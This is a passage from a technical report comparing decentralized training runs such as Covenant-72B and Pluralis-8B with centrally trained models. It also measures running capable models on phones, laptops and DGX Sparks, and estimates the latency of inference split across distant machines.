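*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the first three runs in the table. *AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth, in which the start-up Pluralis trained the model Pluralis-8B with its Agora system. The FLOP totals for Consilience and Covenant-72B are estimates from a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token.

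| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP | Machines at one time | Time spent communicating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 14 servers with 8 H100s each | 18% |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | – | – |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 17 participants on average, with at least 8 B200s each | 5.5% |
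| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | about 60 from contributors and 44 from Pluralis, with one graphics card each | about a third, for contributors |

INTELLECT-1 and Consilience accepted only approved participants. The two 2026 runs were open to anyone whose hardware met the requirements.

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo, and its servers trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for 8 minutes. Covenant-72B trained a model seven times as large, but exchanging updates took only 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training because it used SparseLoCo and sent 1.6% of the values in each update.

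The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the link speeds Lidin and colleagues give, at most 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. With their compression settings, each participant's update is about 2 GB. Downloading 19 such updates at 500 Mbit/s would take about ten minutes. To finish in 70 seconds, participants would have needed more than 4 Gbit/s, which is common in data centers but rare in homes. If the stated speeds are right, communication would have taken well over a third of the time.

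Before Agora, Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model over a volunteer network. In that run, called Node0, the machines had to exchange compressed gradients before every step, so slow connections delayed all of them. In Pluralis-8B, machines with the same layers averaged 5% of their parameters every 20 steps while training continued. The contributors' graphics cards still typically waited 139 milliseconds for data for every 276 milliseconds of computing.

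Nous Research has also run smaller jobs on Psyche, the network it used for Consilience. *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* reports that a 2024 test trained a 15-billion-parameter model. Later, 24 Psyche nodes fine-tuned Hermes 4.3, and *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the exchanges between nodes added no time because they took place entirely while the nodes were computing. However, fine-tuning takes much less computation than pre-training because it starts from a finished model.

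The start-up Macrocosmos has since reported a run with a larger model, Orion-100B. With 100 billion parameters, it would have to be trained on about 800 billion tokens to exceed the computation used for Covenant-72B.

### How the models compare with centrally trained ones

Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on the first three models and on several that companies or research groups had trained in ordinary clusters. The table shows three of the seven tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. The FLOP figures for the centrally trained models use the same rule of thumb.

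| Model | Where it trained | Total FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 | 70.3 | 44.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7 | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Consilience | Internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 | 63.7 | 31.1 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 80.6 | 56.8 |
| K2 Diamond | One cluster | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 82.9 | 53.8 |
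| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 84.3 | 57.4 |

Covenant-72B did about as well as K2 Diamond, which used slightly more computation. Consilience did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests, despite using about five times as much computation. Its training text included other languages and computer code, which these tests barely measure, so its low scores don't necessarily reflect a problem with training over the internet.

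The same caution applies to Covenant-72B's good scores. Its developers ended training with 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text, including examples of following instructions, and it competes with old models such as Llama 2, from 2023. Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it may seem old-fashioned in 2026.

INTELLECT-1 also looks dated. Epoch AI estimates that it was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model released around the same time and trained with a similar amount of computation.

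For a more controlled comparison with Pluralis-8B, Pluralis trained a reference model in one cluster, with the same design and compression, for 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The reference model's loss was only slightly lower, so unreliable machines and missed exchanges seem to have done little harm. But both models used compression, so the comparison doesn't show how much the compression itself reduced quality.

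For each unit of its GPUs' rated computing power, Pluralis-8B processed 63% as many tokens as a typical centralized training run of an 8-billion-parameter model on H100s.

### Consumer graphics cards and data center chips

Each participant in INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B had to hold a complete copy of the model, as Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* points out. For Covenant-72B this meant a server that costs about $50 an hour. Anyone could join in principle, but few people can afford a server like that. The chip timings imply that the run took about 80 days, so renting an average of 17 of these servers would have cost around $1.6 million.

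INTELLECT-1 ran on H100s, which are also data center chips. Consilience's training state would have taken up hundreds of gigabytes, far more than a home computer can hold. Nous Research describes Psyche as a way to use idle chips in data centers. None of these three runs used a network of home computers.

These runs also did not need many sites for electricity, so the developers spread the work out by choice. At 1.4 kW each, INTELLECT-1's 112 H100s would have drawn about 160 kW, which one small data center could supply. With 17 participants, Covenant-72B probably ran in no more than about 17 locations at a time. It may have used fewer, because people who rent from the same provider can end up in the same building.

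Pluralis-8B is the only one of the four that used many consumer graphics cards. Of the 330 machines that contributors supplied over the 40 days, 55% had a consumer card, either the RTX 4090 or the RTX 5090. Another 23% had workstation cards, and 22% had the L40S, a data center card. By the end, the L40S was the most common card, in 35% of active machines. Pluralis excluded more powerful data center chips to show that the system could work without them.

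A consumer card isn't necessarily in a home, though, because cloud companies rent them out too. Avraham and colleagues don't report how many machines were in homes, but several of their figures suggest that many weren't:

- The machines had a median of 504 GB of main memory, many times more than a normal home computer. Pluralis required at least 80 GB, which already excluded most gaming PCs.
- Pluralis estimated that a contributor might have to send 113 to 186 Mbit/s, two to three times what a typical home connection can upload.
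- The median download speed was 703 Mbit/s.

The machines with the longest network delays mostly had consumer cards, and none with delays above 60 milliseconds had an L40S, so some may well have been in homes. But Pluralis turned away any machine with a round-trip delay above 80 milliseconds, and the median was 28. If Pluralis measured the delay to its own machines, half the contributors were within about 2,800 km of those machines by fiber, so many could have been on the same synchronous grid.

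### How machines joined and left

The Covenant-72B training run accepted updates from up to 20 participants per round. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update each round and 16.9 had theirs accepted. At least 70 different participants contributed in total. Covenant AI tried to keep slightly more participants active than it needed so that it could quickly replace any that dropped out. Even so, fewer participants than expected were active for part of the run, and the developers had to lengthen the training schedule to reach their target number of tokens.

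Agora, by contrast, had more volunteers than places. Computers at 612 internet addresses asked to join, but Pluralis limited the run to 60 contributors' machines at a time and admitted only 208 of the addresses. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

A new machine in Agora can't contribute to training immediately, because the model changes while the machine downloads its layers. For the first 400 steps, it only receives updates. For the next 100, it processes text to warm up its optimizer, but the other machines don't yet include its parameters in their averages. At about 50 seconds per step, this takes about seven hours. Machines returning after a long power cut would probably face the same delay.

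Near step 40,000, a large group of contributors' machines left the run at the same time, which was the event most like a regional power cut. Avraham and colleagues don't know why they left, but mention an outage at a computing provider as one possible cause. The loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention.

Pluralis also tested what happens when machines leave during training, using a 1-billion-parameter model. When it removed half the machines from each middle stage of the pipeline, the loss stayed close to that of a run without departures. Machines that stayed connected but kept failing to exchange parameters did more damage. Training slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed an exchange, and sped up again once the faulty ones were gone. In Pluralis-8B, a machine therefore shut itself down if it failed in two of any three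 consecutive exchanges.

### How the runs caught bad contributions

An open run needs protection from participants who send useless or harmful updates, especially if it pays them. Covenant-72B used a program called Gauntlet, which works roughly as follows:

1. A validator applies a participant's update to the model and measures how much the loss falls on a small amount of text. To save time, it tests only some participants in each round and keeps a running ranking.
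2. It compares the improvement on the text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. If the update helps more with the other text, the participant gets a negative score, since it probably copied someone else's work or skipped its own.
3. It runs quick checks on everyone, for example to see whether a participant's model is still in step with the shared one.
4. The best-scoring updates go into the average. Before that, the software rescales them so that one unusually large update can't dominate.

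Agora mostly checks machines before they join. A program called the Authorizer checks the hardware, the connection and the owner's account, and verifies that the software is unmodified. It then issues a signed credential, which other machines can check without contacting the Authorizer. The credential expires quickly, and Pluralis can expel a machine by not renewing it. These checks seem weaker than Gauntlet against a participant who is admitted and then sends subtly bad values, because Agora doesn't test how each contribution affects the model.

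### What stayed central

Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that Pluralis-8B wasn't fully decentralized and depended on Pluralis's own machines. The model had seven stages, and contributors could join only the middle five. Pluralis ran the first and last stages on cloud machines, which provided 30% of the run's rated computing power. It also had four machines in each of the middle stages. If those were as powerful as the machines in the first and last stages, Pluralis supplied about 56% of the total.

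This meant the run could survive losing contributors but not losing Pluralis. The company had machines in every stage, so it could have continued more slowly without outside help, as it did for the first 5,000 steps. Contributors had no copy of the first or last stage, so a power cut to all of Pluralis's machines in either stage would have stopped training. Pluralis held the full model in this run, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever does.

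Pluralis's machines also did all the averaging, because a contributor who left mid-exchange could have disrupted it for everyone. New contributors got the model from cloud storage, and the Authorizer was a single service. Losing it wouldn't have stopped training immediately, but no new machines could have joined, and the existing credentials would soon have expired.

Covenant-72B relied on fewer machines of its own, but its participants still depended on some shared parts. They uploaded their updates to storage at Cloudflare, a large internet company, and downloaded one another's from there. The validator chose which updates to use. Coordination and rewards went through Bittensor, a blockchain network (a shared record kept on many computers) with its own cryptocurrency. If a power cut stopped the validator, participants could keep training separately for a while but would have no agreed set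 of updates to combine.

Covenant AI later left Bittensor over a dispute about control. Its founder, Sam Dare, said that the promise that no single entity controls the network "is a lie", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. Many computers can keep a blockchain running through a local power cut even if a few people control its rules, so Dare's complaint matters more to whether a government order could stop the network than to whether a blackout could. But Bittensor's currency fell 15% after Covenant AI announced its departure, which makes rewards paid in it less attractive.

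Psyche also uses a blockchain, Solana, to track the state of a run, while the machines send updates directly to each other. It therefore doesn't need storage at one company, as Covenant-72B does, or averaging on one company's machines, as Agora does.

### How far these runs are behind the largest ones

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the computation used in decentralized training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The largest run still used about a thousandth of the computation used to train frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Frontier runs had been growing about fivefold a year, so if both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI did not expect it to catch up before 2030.

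The published runs of 2026 suggest slower growth. Covenant-72B, reported in March 2026, used about eight times as much computation as Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, reported in December 2024. That is roughly fivefold growth a year. At 20-fold a year, computation would have grown about 40-fold. Pluralis-8B, which finished in June 2026, used half as much computation as INTELLECT-1. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and Orion-100B may have been larger than Covenant-72B, but the published runs give little sign that decentralized training is gaining on the frontier.

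The frontier may also be closer than Epoch AI assumed. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models used under 10^26 FLOP, which is at most about 200 times the computation used for Covenant-72B. He also wrote that outsiders had usually overestimated the computation behind Claude models, so the gap to these models is smaller than 1,000-fold mainly because Anthropic needed less computation than people thought. A 200-fold gap would close in just under four years if decentralized runs grew 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold, but it would not close if both grew fivefold.

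These models are also further behind than the amount of computation used to train them suggests. Kaplan attributes most of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms, and Covenant-72B performs like models from 2023. Decentralized developers can adopt better algorithms once those are public, but companies keep many of them secret.

The amount of hardware available at one time is another way to measure the gap. Epoch AI put the effective speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. But the batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues published imply about 7 × 10^16, which would make the network more than 4,000 times slower. At this lower speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 45 years. Finishing in 100 days would require about 2,900 participants with eight B200s each, at a rental cost of around $350 million,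 before counting the extra computation that many replicas need.

Epoch AI considers gathering enough chips a bigger obstacle to the growth of decentralized networks than bandwidth. Based on a comparison with Folding@home and Bitcoin, it estimates that these networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold, a range too wide to be much use as a forecast.

Past growth is a weak guide for other reasons too. The first runs were so small that a few dozen servers were enough for a huge percentage increase, but the next 200-fold increase would take thousands. A handful of start-ups account for most of the recent growth, and they may change direction. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a later and larger project, in a central cluster. After Consilience, Nous Research said in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it was moving "from provability to performance" and would train several new models in parallel. Agora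 attracted many more volunteers than it could use, but their graphics cards are much less powerful than the servers in Covenant-72B. Pluralis also kept the number of machines per stage low, partly because more copies would have been harder to keep in agreement.

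## Measurements of capable models on small machines

The training runs over the internet mostly needed data center chips, but a finished model can run on much less powerful hardware. A laptop or desktop computer that holds a complete copy can keep running it even if every data center loses power, as long as the computer itself has power. The amount of memory limits how large a model the computer can run, and the memory's speed limits how fast the model generates text.

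### How much memory a model needs

For the parameters, the calculation is simple:

memory for parameters = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 4 bits, a common choice for small machines, each parameter takes up half a byte, compared with 16 bytes during training.

The machine also needs working memory for the text it is processing. For each token so far, every layer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again for the next token. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text:

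working memory = tokens × layers × 2 × numbers per list × bytes per number

A 30-billion-parameter model might have 64 layers and store two lists of 1,024 numbers per layer for each token. At 2 bytes per number, that takes about 0.26 MB per token, or 2.6 GB for a text of 10,000 tokens. At about 57,000 tokens, the working memory is as large as the parameters stored at 4 bits each.

For the phone-sized model, the table assumes 36 layers with lists of the same length. For the largest model, it assumes DeepSeek-V3's compressed format, which stores about 0.07 MB per token.

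| Model | Parameters at 16 bits | Parameters at 4 bits | Working memory for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters (phone-sized) | 8 GB | 2 GB | 1.5 GB |
| 30 billion parameters | 60 GB | 15 GB | 2.6 GB |
| 1 trillion parameters, mixture of experts | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 0.7 GB |

The machine has to store every parameter of a mixture-of-experts model, including those the current token doesn't use, because the next token may use them.

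Real 4-bit models are about a quarter larger than the formula gives, mainly because developers keep some parts at higher precision. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, would be 13.5 GB by the formula but is about 17 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*. The 753-billion-parameter GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is 470 GB instead of 377 GB. A trillion-parameter model could therefore need over 600 GB.

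A model's name can also understate its size. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on December 4, 2026, and the headline of 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) gives its memory requirement as 18 GB. That is about right for 35 billion parameters at 4 bits each, but Qwen's download page lists 57 billion. The other 22 billion are mostly lookup tables for short sequences of tokens, according to TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026). The 18 GB figure probably excludes them, perhaps because a computer can keep such tables in slower memory.

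Quantization reduces quality somewhat, though usually not much at 4 bits. Kurtic, Marques and colleagues (2024) ran over 500,000 evaluations of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. An 8-bit floating-point format lost almost nothing, 8-bit integers lost 1–3%, and 4-bit parameters did about as well as the 8-bit integers. Those models are now old, and small errors could matter more in long tasks, where each step builds on the last.

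### What limits the speed

To produce one token, the chips have to read every parameter the model uses for that token. With a single user, reading takes much longer than the arithmetic, so the upper limit is roughly:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token

Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card has 32 GB of memory, which it reads at 1,800 GB per second. With the 17 GB version of Qwen3.8 27B, it could produce at most about 106 tokens per second. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, can hold a much larger model because its processor and graphics chip share 128 GB of memory, but it reads only 273 GB per second. Its limit for the same Qwen model is about 16 tokens per second, and Nvidia (2026) measured about 12.

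A mixture-of-experts model reads less from memory because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Qwen3.5 35B A3B uses 3 billion of its 35 billion. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* lists its speed on hosted services as 170 tokens per second, compared with 48 for Qwen3.8 27B, which uses all its parameters for each token. Some software also predicts several tokens ahead and checks them all in one pass, which can raise speed above the simple limit.

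A model processes a prompt faster than it generates a response, because it processes many of the prompt's tokens at once. In Nvidia's test, GLM 5.3 running on eight linked Sparks processed 1,600 prompt tokens per second and generated 31 tokens per second.

The same effect makes a machine with one user inefficient. At 8 bits per parameter, an H100 can read about 3.35 trillion parameters per second. Each parameter takes two operations per token, so at 2 × 10^15 operations per second the chip could apply each parameter to about 300 tokens in the time it takes to read it. A single conversation needs only one token at a time, which leaves over 99% of the arithmetic capacity idle. A large service combines the requests of many users and reads each parameter once for all of them.

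Serving several users at once brings only a modest gain in total output on a small cluster. Nvidia's eight Sparks produced 67 tokens per second in total with eight users, just over twice as many as with one. GLM 5.3 is a mixture of experts, so different users' tokens use different parameters, and the machines have to read more parameters when serving more users.

### Phones and laptops

Phones can run models with a few billion parameters, but the battery limits how much text they can generate. *AgentStop* (2026) cites tests in which a model with 2 billion parameters used about 3 milliampere-hours per 100 tokens (60 to 80 English words) on an iPhone 14 Pro. That is about 0.1% of the battery, so a full charge would last for about 100,000 tokens if the phone did nothing else. At a typical battery voltage, each token takes about 0.4 joules.

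Better energy figures for phones are scarce. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026) tested phones under sustained load, but because of measurement limits it reports energy per token only for a laptop graphics chip and a small AI accelerator.

In TWiT's *Why Your Laptop Runs AI So Slowly* (2026), a MacBook Air with an M2 chip and 16 GB of memory ran a 9-billion-parameter model at 13 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. A Mac Studio desktop with an M5 Max chip ran the same model at 82 tokens per second.

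More expensive laptops can hold larger models. *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026) describes running the 17 GB version on a 128 GB MacBook Pro and a DGX Spark. One request for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle took 21 minutes at about 20 tokens per second. Most of that time was spent generating 22,276 tokens of reasoning before the answer.

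A smaller model doesn't always save energy. In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues tested 18 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on an RTX 4060 Ti, a mid-range graphics card. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model used up to 8.6 times as much energy per token as the most efficient model. But a 0.8-billion-parameter model used an unusually large amount of energy per prompt in reasoning mode, because it wrote so much before answering.

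### Desktop computers and servers

Two linked Sparks have 256 GB of memory, enough for some models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Speed depends heavily on the model. Classmethod's *Tried running DeepSeek V4 Flash-0731 at 284B on two DGX Spark units* reports 76 tokens per second for a 284-billion-parameter model. A user on Nvidia's forum reports only 5.2 tokens per second for Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B-A55B, which has 550 billion parameters.

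That model uses 55 billion parameters per token, so the machines had to read a lot of data from memory for each token, even at about 2 bits per parameter. The user also gave each Spark half of the layers. With a single conversation, only one machine works at a time, so the second Spark added memory but no speed.

Nvidia announced official support for eight linked Sparks in October 2026. In its tests, tensor parallelism raised the speed of Qwen3.8 27B from 12 tokens per second on one machine to 52 on eight. Eight machines were only 4.4 times as fast as one because they spend part of their time exchanging partial results. Without software written specifically for this exchange, they were three times as fast.

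| Machine | Total memory | Model | Tokens per second for one user | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Air (M2) | 16 GB | Qwen3.5 9B | 13 | TWiT |
| Mac Studio (M5 Max) | 48 GB | Qwen3.5 9B | 82 | TWiT |
| RTX 5090 card | 32 GB | Qwen3.8 27B, 4 bits | up to about 106 | calculated limit |
| One DGX Spark | 128 GB | Qwen3.8 27B, 4 bits | 12 | Nvidia (vendor) |
| Two DGX Sparks | 256 GB | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 284B | 76 | Classmethod |
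| Two DGX Sparks | 256 GB | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550B, 2 bits | 5.2 | forum user |
| Eight DGX Sparks | 1,024 GB | Qwen3.8 27B, 4 bits | 52 | Nvidia (vendor) |
| Eight DGX Sparks | 1,024 GB | GLM 5.3, 753B, 4 bits | 31 | Nvidia (vendor) |

A Spark's power adapter supplies 240 watts, so eight Sparks draw at most about 1.9 kW, little more than one H100 with its share of a data center's cooling and other equipment. At that power, GLM 5.3 would use about 62 joules per token with one user and 29 with eight users, but these are upper limits because the machines may draw less. In *Best Personal AI Hardware*, rothgar (2026) measured the power several desktop machines drew at the wall socket. For a single user, rothgar recommended a Spark running a 35-billion-parameter mixture of experts, the most efficient of the "smarter" models in the test.

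One Spark cost $4,699 in February 2026, up from $3,999 because of the memory shortage, according to *How to Run Your Own Local LLM* (2026). Eight would cost about $37,600, not counting network equipment. That is about what it costs to rent a server with eight B200s for a month at $50 an hour, the rate for the servers in the Covenant-72B run.

A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, enough to hold GLM 5.3 at 4 bits and leave about 170 GB for users' texts. Its chips can read memory at about 27,000 GB per second, 12 times as fast as eight Sparks, while the server draws about 8.6 kW before cooling, 4.5 times as much power. It is therefore more energy-efficient even with one user, and its advantage is much bigger with hundreds. To match the Sparks' 29 joules per token, it would have to produce about 300 tokens per second in total, which is easy for a busy server.

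### How capable the models are

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many tests into a Progress Index for comparing models over time. The scores below come from the company's *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, a newer Korean edition (*소형 오픈 웨이트 AI 모델 비교(4B~40B)*), and Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The memory column uses the simple formula.

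| Model | Parameters | Memory for parameters at 4 bits | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 7B | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 263 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 303 |
| Qwen4 35B A3B | 57 billion, with lookup tables | 28.5 GB | 300 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 323 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (not downloadable) | – | – | 368 |

Differences of a few points mean little, since another model's score fell from 306 to 299 between the two editions. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model of any size, scored 337.

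The small models do best on questions with short answers. Qwen3.8 27B scored 90.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. Epoch AI lists 85% for GPT-5, OpenAI's best model in August 2025. Qwen3.5 4B, which is small enough to run on a phone, scored 71.2% without its reasoning mode, according to Design for Online's *Qwen3.5 4B (Non-reasoning)* (2026). GPT-4o scored 49% in May 2024.

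Qwen3.8 27B scores much lower on harder practical tests. On Terminal-Bench, in which a model has to complete tasks on a computer's command line, it scored 79.8% on version 2.1 but only 5.6% on version 4.1. In August 2026 it had looked nearly as good as the largest open-weight models. Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that it was only one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 28 times as many parameters. Artificial Analysis later revised this index, which it uses to compare current models, and Qwen3.8 27B scored 20 on the new version. These drops show that the older tests had become too easy to separate good models, but they don't measure how far behind Qwen3.8 27B is, because other models' scores also fell when the tests got harder.

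智东西 reports that Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 25 on the revised index, just below the much larger Mistral Large 4 at 26. Qwen4-35B-A3B's score is the highest of any model with under 150 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis timed Qwen3.8 27B on Alibaba's own service. If it also tests quality on hosted versions, a 4-bit copy at home may do slightly worse than its scores suggest.

### How far one graphics card is behind the frontier

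In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best model a single top gaming graphics card could run was 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. It still lists this estimate for consumer hardware, but newer scores allow a rough update.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also combines many tests, a 35-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in February 2026 scores 144, according to Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*. The frontier first passed that level in March 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, so the lag was about 11 months. Epoch AI gives an uncertainty range of 142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini's score. Since the frontier gains about 14 points a year, the lag could easily be a couple of months shorter or longer.

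The Progress Index allows an estimate for December 2026:

1. Claude Fable 5 had already reached 323 by June 9, according to Raschka. Qwen4 35B A3B scores 300, so it is at least six months behind.
2. The frontier then rose by another 45 points, to 368, in at most 177 days.
3. If it had risen at the same pace before June, it would have passed 300 about three months before it reached 323.

This puts the lag at about nine months. If the frontier moved only half as fast before June, the lag would be a year. It also varies over time. By the same method, Qwen3.8 27B was about five months behind when it came out in August, but since then small models have barely improved on this index while the frontier has advanced. Epoch AI's range of 6 to 12 months therefore still looks about right for benchmark scores.

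Models that run on phones are further behind. The investor Tunguz found that one matched GPT-4o after 23 months. The comparison uses HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, so the lag is probably longer for more demanding work.

The gap is smaller for people who can run the largest open-weight models. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier in December 2026, and Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of the year. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. But such models need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so they have to run on a server or a cluster of desktop machines rather than one graphics card.

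### Long tasks

Benchmark scores probably make small models look more useful than they are. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimize small models for particular tests. Models with similar scores can also differ a lot in usefulness. By Raschka's measure, the large open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind the frontier at its release in January 2025. Yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that companies pay for.

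On long tasks, the largest open-weight models aren't unusually far behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models lag by 4.4 months, based on how long a task takes a person. Most of these models are far too big for one card.

Small machines are also slow. Qwen3.8 27B averaged 27.9 minutes per task in Artificial Analysis' revised index, running on a hosted service that produced about 50 tokens per second. If it spent nearly all of that time generating tokens, it produced about 85,000 per task, which would take a single DGX Spark about two hours at 12 tokens per second. The model on TWiT's MacBook Air was still working on a scheduling question after 30 minutes.

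Turning off reasoning saves a lot of time but makes the model worse. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8 27B generated 37.5 million tokens over the whole index instead of 128 million, and its score fell from 20 to 10. At the low reasoning setting, it generated 77 million tokens and scored 16, which may be a better compromise on a slow machine.

Agents must also read web pages, files and the results of their own actions. *AgentStop* notes that coding tasks often require thousands or tens of thousands of output tokens, and that the input can be ten times as long when an agent searches for information. Even with the 2-billion-parameter model, a task with 50,000 output tokens would use half an iPhone's battery, not counting the input.

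A model a few months behind the frontier also can't necessarily do most of a person's job, because frontier models can't reliably do that either. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it sets for employees (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

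## Tests of inference spread over distant machines

A desktop computer can run a model for one person or a small team, but a service with millions of users needs many copies of the model. The copies can run in different cities because they don't need to exchange data with each other. Distance matters much more when one copy is too large for the machines at any one site, or when a training run depends on the copies' output.

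### Complete copies at many sites

Large providers already run copies of models in many places. Cloudflare runs models within 50 milliseconds of 95% of internet users, according to *Unweight* (Galicer, Nikulin and Branch). Google sells the multi-cluster GKE Inference Gateway, software that pools chips in several regions and routes each request to one of the clusters. Lorica (2026) reports in *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* that when Google tried it across clusters in the United States and Europe, routing added less than 1% overhead. That is plausible, since a round trip across the Atlantic takes only about a tenth of a second, far less time than a model needs to write most answers.

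According to Google Cloud, the gateway automatically sends requests elsewhere if a cluster or a whole region has problems. Requests that the lost site was already answering are harder to save, because the working memory for each conversation (the KV cache) is held on the site's chips and disappears when they lose power. Another site can take over only if it can get the text of the conversation, and it then has to process that text from the beginning. Google Cloud describes the same reprocessing in normal operation, when a request reaches a chip that doesn't have the conversation in memory.

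In a short chat, the user would barely notice the delay from reprocessing the conversation. A coding agent might have 100,000 tokens of files and earlier steps to reprocess, which would take about a minute at the 1,600 tokens per second that Nvidia measured on eight linked Sparks. Data center chips would be much faster.

The remaining sites also need room for the extra work:

load on each remaining site = previous load × number of sites ÷ number of remaining sites

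If ten equal sites are 80% busy and one fails, the other nine will be 89% busy. With only four sites, the other three would need to run at 107% of capacity, so about 6% of requests would have to wait or fail. The load would be higher for the first few minutes, while the remaining sites reprocess the conversations they have taken over. Google's 1% figure covers routing overhead but doesn't account for the sudden loss of a region when the others are nearly full.

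### One copy split over distant machines

When a model is too big for one machine, several machines can each hold some of its layers, as the two Sparks did with Nemotron 3 Ultra. The machines can also be in different cities, but then the network delay slows every token.

Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, so a token has to pass through all the machines in order. The model can't start on the next token until it has chosen the current one, because the current token is part of the input for the next. With a single conversation, therefore:

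time per token = computing time on all machines + network delay on all links

Suppose ten machines each hold a tenth of a model's layers, and a message takes 50 milliseconds to get from one machine to the next. Each token requires ten messages, nine to carry the intermediate results forward and one to return the chosen token to the first machine. The network delay is therefore 500 milliseconds per token, so the model can't write more than two tokens per second even if the computing takes no time. An answer of 500 tokens would take over four minutes. The roughly 85,000 tokens that Qwen3.8 27B needed for an average task in Artificial Analysis' index would take almost 12 hours.

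Faster links barely help with this, because the messages are small. For a model with a width of 8,192, each token needs about 16 kilobytes per link, which takes 2 milliseconds to send at 60 Mbit/s. Bandwidth matters more for a long prompt, since the machines process many of its tokens together. A prompt of 10,000 tokens needs about 160 megabytes per link, which takes 22 seconds to send at the same speed.

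The table shows some ways to reduce the delay, again ignoring computing time.

| Arrangement | Network delay per pass | Tokens per second, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 machines, 50 ms apart | 500 ms | 2 |
| The same, with 3 tokens confirmed per pass | 500 ms | 6 |
| 2 machines, 50 ms apart | 100 ms | 10 |
| 10 machines, 5 ms apart | 50 ms | 20 |

The second row uses software that guesses several tokens ahead and checks them in a single pass. The last row requires machines within about 1,000 km of each other by fiber, and in practice closer, so they would often be on the same grid. Placing a split model's machines closer together therefore makes it faster but also makes a single power cut more likely to reach all of them. Tensor parallelism would be far slower over long distances because the machines must exchange results at every layer. With 80 layers and 50 milliseconds per exchange, each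 token would take at least four seconds.

Petals, a volunteer system that Borzunov and colleagues presented in 2022, showed that a model can run split across computers on the internet. Each volunteer's graphics card ran some of the layers of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and together the cards produced about one token per second. That was fast enough to follow but slower than most people read. Today's reasoning models would take much longer to answer at that speed, because they write far more text first.

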